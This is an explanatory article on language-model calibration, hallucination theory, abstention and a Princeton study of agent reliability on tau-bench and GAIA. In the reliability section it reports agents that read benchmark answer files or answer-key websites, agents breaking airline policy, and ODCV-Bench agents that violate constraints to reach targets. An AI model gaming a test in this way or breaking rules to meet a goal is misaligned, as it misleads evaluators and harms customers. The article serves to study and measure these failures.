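A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group.

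Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

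The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% in the other five, of which two are right.

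- The gaps are 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the calibration error is 15 points.
- Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and a lower one in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.
- Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

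Two other models that also get six of the ten right show how far the measures can diverge.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 15 points | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 100% on the six right answers, 99% on the four wrong ones | 40 points | 1.00 | 0.392 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. The last model is badly calibrated, but a user who noticed that its 99% answers were wrong could find every error.

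Poor discrimination is usually a worse fault than poor calibration, because a user with a record of past answers can correct for poor calibration. Reading the first model's 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%, for example, would bring its calibration error to zero and its Brier score to 0.20. No such correction helps with a model that states the same confidence every time.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than any model in the table, even though its stated confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

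### Why training produces confident errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, gives a two-part explanation of why models make false statements. The first part concerns pretraining, the text-prediction stage, which produces what researchers call a base model. The paper shows that a base model will produce false statements even if every statement in its training text is true.

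Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if the tester counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ,

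where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their actual share of the text.

A simple example is a birthday that never appears in the training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date to be an error. Its only mistake is on the true date, but valid statements make up half of the test, so its error rate when judging is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate when writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

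A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict the training text badly and so have a large δ, because people who write about birthdays usually state a date. Pretraining rewards good prediction, which pushes δ towards zero, so the model can't avoid the errors this way.

A base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version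 in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

The theory fits invented references less well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, points out that most publications appear in many places, so few should count as one-off facts. Yet models have often invented references. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

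The second part of the explanation is that developers could train a model after pretraining to decline questions it can't answer, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing, so even an unlikely guess raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave only a little.

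The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to establish that benchmark scores are the reason models keep guessing. Developers select models partly by these scores, but they can also penalise wrong answers in training, whatever the public leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues later asked four models factual questions without mentioning any scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of them, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%. The two models' developers face much the same leaderboards, so the incentive to guess can't be the only influence on how often models guess.

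### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

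OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA's factual questions. The last four rows below come from applying the scoring rule to the post's figures.

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
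| Score at t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −651 | −212 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on plain accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one, and few users would set the penalty that low. But 54% of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than either model's score at each of the three thresholds.

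Neither model was told about the penalty, so the negative scores don't show how well they could have followed the rule. o4-mini's original lead in accuracy came from guessing more often. Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison with instructions, and when they told GPT-5-mini to guess whenever it was unsure, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

The rerun also gives a rough measure of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. With the instruction, it attempted 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of about 9% on those extra questions. The questions it had declined were much harder for it than the ones it had answered.

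Larger models also adjusted when told the penalty for a wrong answer, but not by enough. At a penalty of 1 point, telling GPT-5 the rule raised its score from 5 to 18 per hundred questions, and xAI's Grok 4 went from 2 to 22. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. In ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and the model has to work out from the request how serious a mistake would be.

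### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They number all possible prompts and all the models in a broad class that includes every current one. Then they define a hypothetical set of correct answers in which the answer to the first prompt differs from the first model's output, the answer to the second differs from the second model's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, whatever its design or training data. If the correct answer to each prompt must instead differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

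The proof is valid, but its assumptions limit how far it applies to real models. Its "truth" is a function built to differ from the models' outputs, whereas a real fact, such as the capital of France, doesn't depend on what any model outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and acknowledges that the argument needs a truth defined from outside the list of models. Xu and colleagues also allow exactly one correct output per prompt, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else.

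The proof also takes no account of how often people use each prompt. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many prompts, but almost nobody would see an error. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, even though the model still fails on infinitely many prompts. This result, too, shows only what is possible in principle, and real training data may fall far short of what it requires.

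The lower bound on base models is more relevant in practice, since it concerns ordinary facts such as birthdays. In the title of the 2023 paper, "calibrated" refers to the probabilities that a base model gives to pieces of text. A model that states its confidence accurately doesn't have to invent facts, since it could state that it is 10% sure of a date or decline to give one.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that combines a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it answers very few questions, so the example doesn't show how many right answers a useful model would have to give up to avoid hallucinating.

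An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives an idea of what is lost when models decline to answer. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then declined to give a final answer if it judged the two inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and penalty scores.

| | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost |
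|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 3.3 |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for most users. But between 9% and 20% of answers were still wrong after the check. A model passes the check if it gives the same false answer twice, so catching those errors requires a better sign of uncertainty than whether the model repeats its answer.

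### Calibration from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early warning about calibration. Before reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for good answers, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate. Afterwards they matched it much less well. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts as evidence that base models are often calibrated and that later training can undo this. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. Most later tests use the confidence that a model states instead, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4.

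Humanity's Last Exam records how confident models say they are in their answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had calibration errors above 70% when every reported score on the exam was below 30% (apparently in mid-2025). This means those models were nearly certain of answers that were mostly wrong.

Later figures on this exam need careful interpretation, because calibration error can fall without any change in how a model expresses confidence. A model that gives 95% confidence on every answer has a calibration error of 75 points if it gets 20% right, but only 40 points if it gets 55% right, the best score in Epoch AI's tables. It answers more questions correctly, but its confidence still doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Calibration error also doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has a calibration error of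 zero.

Results from 2026 tests varied widely by model and subject. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its stated confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. In a second condition, with the evidence buried, its stated confidence was below 90% for only 5 of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. But another 22 wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%, and a user who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave answers with a wider range of stated confidence.

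Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was much better calibrated on chemistry questions than most of the other eleven models in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026). It was right 83.8% of the time, its average stated confidence was also 83.8%, and its calibration error was 2.7 points. Many of the others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated very high confidence almost regardless of the question. The paper also presents a training method that gave a model with only 8 billion parameters calibration comparable to that of the leading commercial models. If that result holds up elsewhere, good calibration doesn't require a frontier model. OpenAI gives a reason to expect this. A small model that has learned no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little must work out which questions it can answer.

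Gemini 3.1 looked better calibrated on the reasoning tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Its calibration error was 12 points, the same as GPT-5.2's and close to Claude Opus 4.5's 13. But on answers given the highest confidence rating, the error was 12 points for Gemini, 5 for Claude and less than 1 for GPT-5.2. A user who acted only on those answers could rely on GPT-5.2's confidence but not on Gemini's. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had a calibration error of 27 points, so high accuracy did not ensure good calibration.

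*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning setting. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than Google's previous generation and, on the usual definition of the score, worse than stating 50% confidence every time. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The paper treats the larger models' better scores as a sign of better calibration, but some of the difference may come from their answering more questions correctly.

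Discrimination matters most where checking takes a lot of work, as in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model assigned a probability to each and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, so about 71% of the time, a conjecture it settled had been assigned a higher probability than one it failed to settle. Ranking the attempts by these probabilities would help a mathematician decide which to read first, but many would be in the wrong order. The AUROC would probably have been higher on a set that included hopeless problems, since those are easier to tell from promising ones.

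### Reasoning training and abstention

Some questions have no definite answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields this training concentrates on. One likely cause is that the training problems nearly always have an answer, so models get little practice in declining.

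*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but answer anyway. If so, models already have the information they need to abstain, and better training could get them to use it more often.

The pattern is different for factual questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't reason before answering. But reasoning models also differ widely from one another. On PersonQA, o1 declined far more often than its successor o3, and on SimpleQA, o4-mini declined 1% of questions while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. Reasoning training alone therefore can't explain how often a model declines. The rewards a developer gives for guessing and declining probably matter more, but developers seldom publish them.

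## Running the same agent task repeatedly

An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's. A customer who gets a wrong answer about refunds from a chatbot may still check it, but an agent with access to the booking system can cancel the wrong flight before anyone reads its reply.

τ-bench, the 2024 test for which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, covers this kind of work. A language model plays a customer with a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes bookings, and it has to follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so a polite conversation that leaves the wrong booking counts as a failure. The first results, such as GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% on retail tasks, are now history.

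### The Princeton study

The most complete study of repeated agent tasks is by Rabanser and colleagues, and its final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, all before GPT-6 Astra.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. One was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against policy. The other benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions take several steps of browsing, reading files or running code, though people answer them correctly more than 90% of the time. An answer has to match the key exactly, apart from formatting.

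Rabanser and colleagues planned five runs of every task under identical conditions. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes failed and with data in altered formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules. The researchers used all these results to calculate scores from 0 to 1 on four dimensions, where higher is better.

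| Dimension | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Average of the scores for outcome, sequence of actions and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | How often and how badly does it break rules? | 1 minus (share of attempts with a violation × average severity) |

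The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging can hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

In their summary for lay readers, Rabanser and colleagues write that models have grown far more capable in two years but "only slightly more reliable". On the study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the lowest-ranked agent has an average accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Whether these figures support the summary's claim depends on what goes into the reliability score.

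### Consistent success and consistent failure

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If the success rate then rises to 90%, consistency returns to 0.64. The agent therefore gets the same consistency score when it usually succeeds as it did when it usually failed.

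Rabanser and colleagues chose this property to separate an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random, because a company can have its staff handle the tasks that the first agent is known to fail. This is sensible, but it means that an agent's score doesn't rise when it goes from always failing a task to always completing it.

We can work out how much this matters from the dashboard's τ-bench results for three models: Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper specifies five runs per task, but these results fit three. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%. Three runs make 78 attempts, and 62 successes out of 78 rounds to 79.5%. If there were three runs, we can also calculate from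 the published scores how many tasks had mixed results. The last four rows below come from that calculation.

| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks that succeeded every time | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
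| Tasks that failed every time | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |
| Mixed tasks, as a share of those with at least one success | 70–88% | 32–33% | 21–22% |

Outcome consistency barely moved because the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. But the number of tasks the agent completed every time rose from at most three to at least 18, so pass^3 rose from at most 12% to at least 69%. For a company that wants its refunds processed correctly, that would be a large gain in reliability.

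The last row matters to someone who has seen an agent succeed at a task once and wonders whether to trust it with that task again. Among tasks that succeeded once, most also failed at least once in three runs with Claude 3 Haiku, compared with about a fifth with GPT-5.5. That is a big improvement, but one success is still a poor basis for leaving the agent unsupervised.

The direction of the trend is clear, but comparing these three models exaggerates it somewhat, since Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024. With 26 tasks, a difference of one task also changes any of the shares by about four percentage points.

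Results are worse on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists its outcome consistency there as 0.60. On average, the chance that two attempts at the same task have different outcomes is (1 − outcome consistency)/2, so GPT-5.5 would succeed on one attempt and fail on the other at least a fifth of the time.

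Middling accuracy doesn't explain this result. The lowest possible consistency for an agent with average success rate m is (2m − 1)², which occurs when it has the same chance of success on every task. For GPT-5.5, which got 62.8% of GAIA right, that minimum is 0.07. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.5% and a minimum close to zero, yet its consistency was 0.73. GPT-5.5 is erratic on these tasks, and on this point the evidence supports Rabanser and colleagues.

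The GAIA table also shows that the score has little to do with usefulness. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate at 79.2%. Another agent gets only 25.7% of the questions right but has an overall reliability of 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5's 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. That may be part of the explanation, but a small model that fails most tasks every time also gets a high score, and that kind of consistency is no use to a user.

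### Different routes and costs

Outcomes make up only a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of overall reliability. Another third depends on the actions the agent takes. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions in two runs, such as how many searches and file reads each contains. They also count how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other.

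Agents vary less in which actions they choose than in the order they take them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for consistency in its choice of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. An unstable order makes an agent's work harder to audit and may point to weak planning. But someone who only wants the right answer doesn't care whether the agent opened the spreadsheet before or after searching the web. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave this measure out.

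The remaining third is based on how much the resources an agent uses (money, time or tool calls) vary from run to run. It equals e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over the types of resource. GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 on GAIA, so v is about 0.5, and its resource use typically varies by about half its average when it repeats a task. On τ-bench it scores 0.84, so v is about 0.17.

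The temperature settings probably count against newer models on all three parts. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness, but reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, so those ran at their defaults. Comparing an old model at zero with a new reasoning model at its default therefore partly compares the settings. This hardly matters to users, who can only use the default, but it weakens the inference that training has failed to make models steadier.

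### The effect of few runs

A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, so its true outcome consistency is 0. In five runs, the closest it can get to a 50% success rate is two or three successes, which score 0.04. Sometimes it will succeed four or five times by luck and score 0.36 or 1. On average it scores 0.2.

In general, the observed score exceeds the true one by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the excess is 0.07 for a task with a 90% success rate. If the τ-bench results come from three runs, the excess is larger, reaching 0.33 for a task with a 50% success rate. When all models get the same number of runs, the bias shouldn't change their order, but it shrinks the differences between them by a fifth with five runs and a third with three, because the least consistent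 agents gain the most. Assuming three runs, removing the bias would lower GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench from 0.83 to about 0.74 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.76 to 0.64.

The first preprint had a different and more serious problem. Its formula calculated the score as one minus the ratio of the variance of the runs to the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. For pass-or-fail results, the method of estimating the variance made the first variance larger than the second by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, or 1.25 for five. The score for any task with mixed results was therefore negative, and the program replaced negative scores with zero. A task scored 0 whether the agent had succeeded four times out of five or two.

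The preprint effectively measured the share of tasks with the same result in every run. In the March 2026 table for τ-bench, the top agent's 0.77 means that 20 of the 26 tasks had unanimous results. Princeton acknowledges that four readers independently noticed the mistake. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible for a pass-or-fail task. It gives partial credit for four successes out of five, but the score no longer adjusts for accuracy. The paper's appendix still describes outcome consistency as adjusted for accuracy and isolated from capability, which isn't true of the final formula.

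The final version also fixed the GAIA set-up. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answers and to recognise the benchmark from its folder names, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted the answer key. An agent that copies the key will look both accurate and consistent. A missing software component had also made every task with an Excel file fail, which lowered accuracy but would have raised the consistency score, since a task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

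### Better calibration with unchanged confidence

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. They found that discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. They suggest that developers may have trained models to be less overconfident.

The τ-bench results for the same three models suggest a simpler explanation. According to the paper, all agents are severely overconfident on this benchmark. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the published calibration error and accuracy gives its average confidence.

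| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Calibration error | 67 points | 27 points | 11 points |
| Implied average confidence | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The calibration error fell from 67 points to 11, but the implied confidence hardly changed. As on Humanity's Last Exam, the error can fall just because models are right more often, so the drop isn't evidence that they have learned to express less confidence.

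Anthropic's newer models are an exception. Rabanser and colleagues singled out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA and found that its successor, Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident there. A model that gets more answers right while stating the same confidence as before can become underconfident only if that confidence was modest to begin with.

The improvement in discrimination on τ-bench is more useful to someone deciding which results to check. But GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 is based on only 16 failed attempts, so the true value could easily be several hundredths higher or lower. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.41 means it was slightly more confident about its failures than its successes.

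On GAIA, discrimination got worse in Google's models. It fell from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is a year newer, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and the GAIA table. The new model seems to report nearly 100% confidence almost every time. If it always reported 100%, its calibration and predictability scores would equal its accuracy. They are 0.79 and 0.80, and its accuracy is 79.2%.

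GPT-5.5 also has a predictability score of 0.80 on GAIA. It is less accurate, but its discrimination is 0.76, so its confidence helps a user find the mistakes. The two models' scores are equal only because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Someone comparing only predictability scores would not learn that GPT-5.5's confidence is useful for finding mistakes while the other model's is almost no help.

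Rabanser and colleagues think the difference between the benchmarks comes from the tasks. In τ-bench, the simulated customer reacts to what the agent does, which may hint at whether the agent is succeeding. On GAIA, the agent finds a figure on a web page and gets no reaction. If this plausible explanation is right, agents will be worst at flagging errors in research and other work where nobody responds to them.

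### Failing tools and reworded requests

Robustness covers how well an agent copes with tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Most models score close to 1 on the first two. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but do worse when instructions are reworded.

Part of the explanation may be that the agents met few technical failures. The test makes 20% of tool calls fail, for example with a timeout or a server error. But in the paper's pseudocode, the testing program retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens for 10.5% of failed calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the real program works the same way, only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would then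 see no errors in about four tasks out of five.

The format changes were also fairly mild. A typical one renames "reservation_id" to "reservationId" or turns 14:00 into 2:00 PM. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a small part of what can change in a real company's systems, so high scores here aren't very reassuring.

Rewording the instructions produced larger differences. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy, with Gemini 2.5 Flash keeping 69% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 88%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 kept 87% and GPT-5.5 kept 100%. The newer model kept more of its accuracy in both comparisons, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for earlier generations.

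The paper gives a good reason why GAIA is harder in this respect. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right one, whereas on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search.

However, the rewordings varied in difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which the agent had to work out from the original. The paper doesn't describe checking meaning as Faghih and colleagues did, so some of the lost accuracy may come from rewordings that dropped or changed a detail.

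### Rule-keeping

The overall score omits the dimension that improved most. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked whether the agent made changes that the customer hadn't authorised, got a payment or refund wrong, skipped an identity check, or let a customer persuade it to break the policy. Going by the published rates, it found at least one violation in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 conversations, but in only 4 of GPT-5.2's and 5 of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

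The judge is a language model from 2024, and Rabanser and colleagues list the lack of human checking as a limitation. The judge would have to be wrong extremely often for its errors to explain the fall from 50 to 5. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ by only one conversation, which is not a meaningful difference.

Serious violations have become rare but still occur, even in the best models. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, though its dashboard gives a slightly different impression for these models. A violation counts as 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. GPT-5.5's five violations add up to 3, and five medium ones would add up to only 2.5, so at least one was high. By the same reasoning, at least one of GPT-5.2's four was high.

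An ordinary customer-service task gives an agent little reason to break a rule. ODCV-Bench, a separate test, puts agents in situations where violating a constraint would help them reach their target. Violations rose in four of nine comparisons between a newer model and its predecessor. This is consistent with the Princeton result, because an agent can make fewer careless mistakes with refunds and still be more willing to break a rule when that would help it. A company therefore can't assume an upgrade will follow its rules as well as the old model did.

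### How small the gains are

On τ-bench, the overall reliability score rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, while accuracy rose by 59 percentage points. Reliability had less room to improve because it started much closer to its maximum. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank by a factor of 2.6 for reliability and 3.9 for accuracy. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than the raw gains suggest.

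Adding safety as a fourth equal part would raise the gain on τ-bench from about 0.19 to 0.24. It would lower the gain on GAIA, where nearly every agent already scores 0.99 or 1 for safety and has almost no room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues have a good reason for reporting safety separately, but a summary that calls the gains small should mention that the total excludes safety, the dimension with the largest practical gain.

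The overall score also depends on capability, although Rabanser and colleagues intended it to be independent. Over five sixths of the rise from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 came from predictability, which improves automatically as accuracy does. Consistency contributed most of the rest, and robustness was slightly lower for GPT-5.5. Without the part that comes from accuracy, the gain would be even smaller. But the consistency score doesn't reflect the change from reliable failure to reliable success, and counting that change would make the gain much larger. The overall score therefore can't show whether reliability has lagged behind capability.

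The separate measures are more useful than the overall score. On structured customer-service tasks, the newest agents in the study succeed every time on far more tasks than the 2024 agents did, and they break far fewer rules. On open-ended research tasks, the newest agents are more accurate, but GPT-5.5 is still erratic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gives less warning of its errors than its predecessors did. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors by the overall score.

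Part of the disagreement is over what "reliability" means. In classical engineering, Rabanser and colleagues explain, it is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a given time under given conditions. By that definition, an agent that always fails has zero reliability, even though its outcome consistency is perfect. They chose not to use the classical definition because there is no agreement yet on what counts as a failure for an agent, which requests it will meet or under what conditions. They describe their measures as provisional until there is. These problems mostly don't arise for a company with a fixed list of tasks and a clear test of success, and in that case pass^k is closer to the classical meaning and easier to interpret.

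### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

An appendix to the paper answers two objections, one of which is that some of the dimensions aren't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out dimensions that don't suit their purpose. That is fair advice for someone choosing an agent, but with it they also concede that the equally weighted total in their headline isn't the right measure for everyone.

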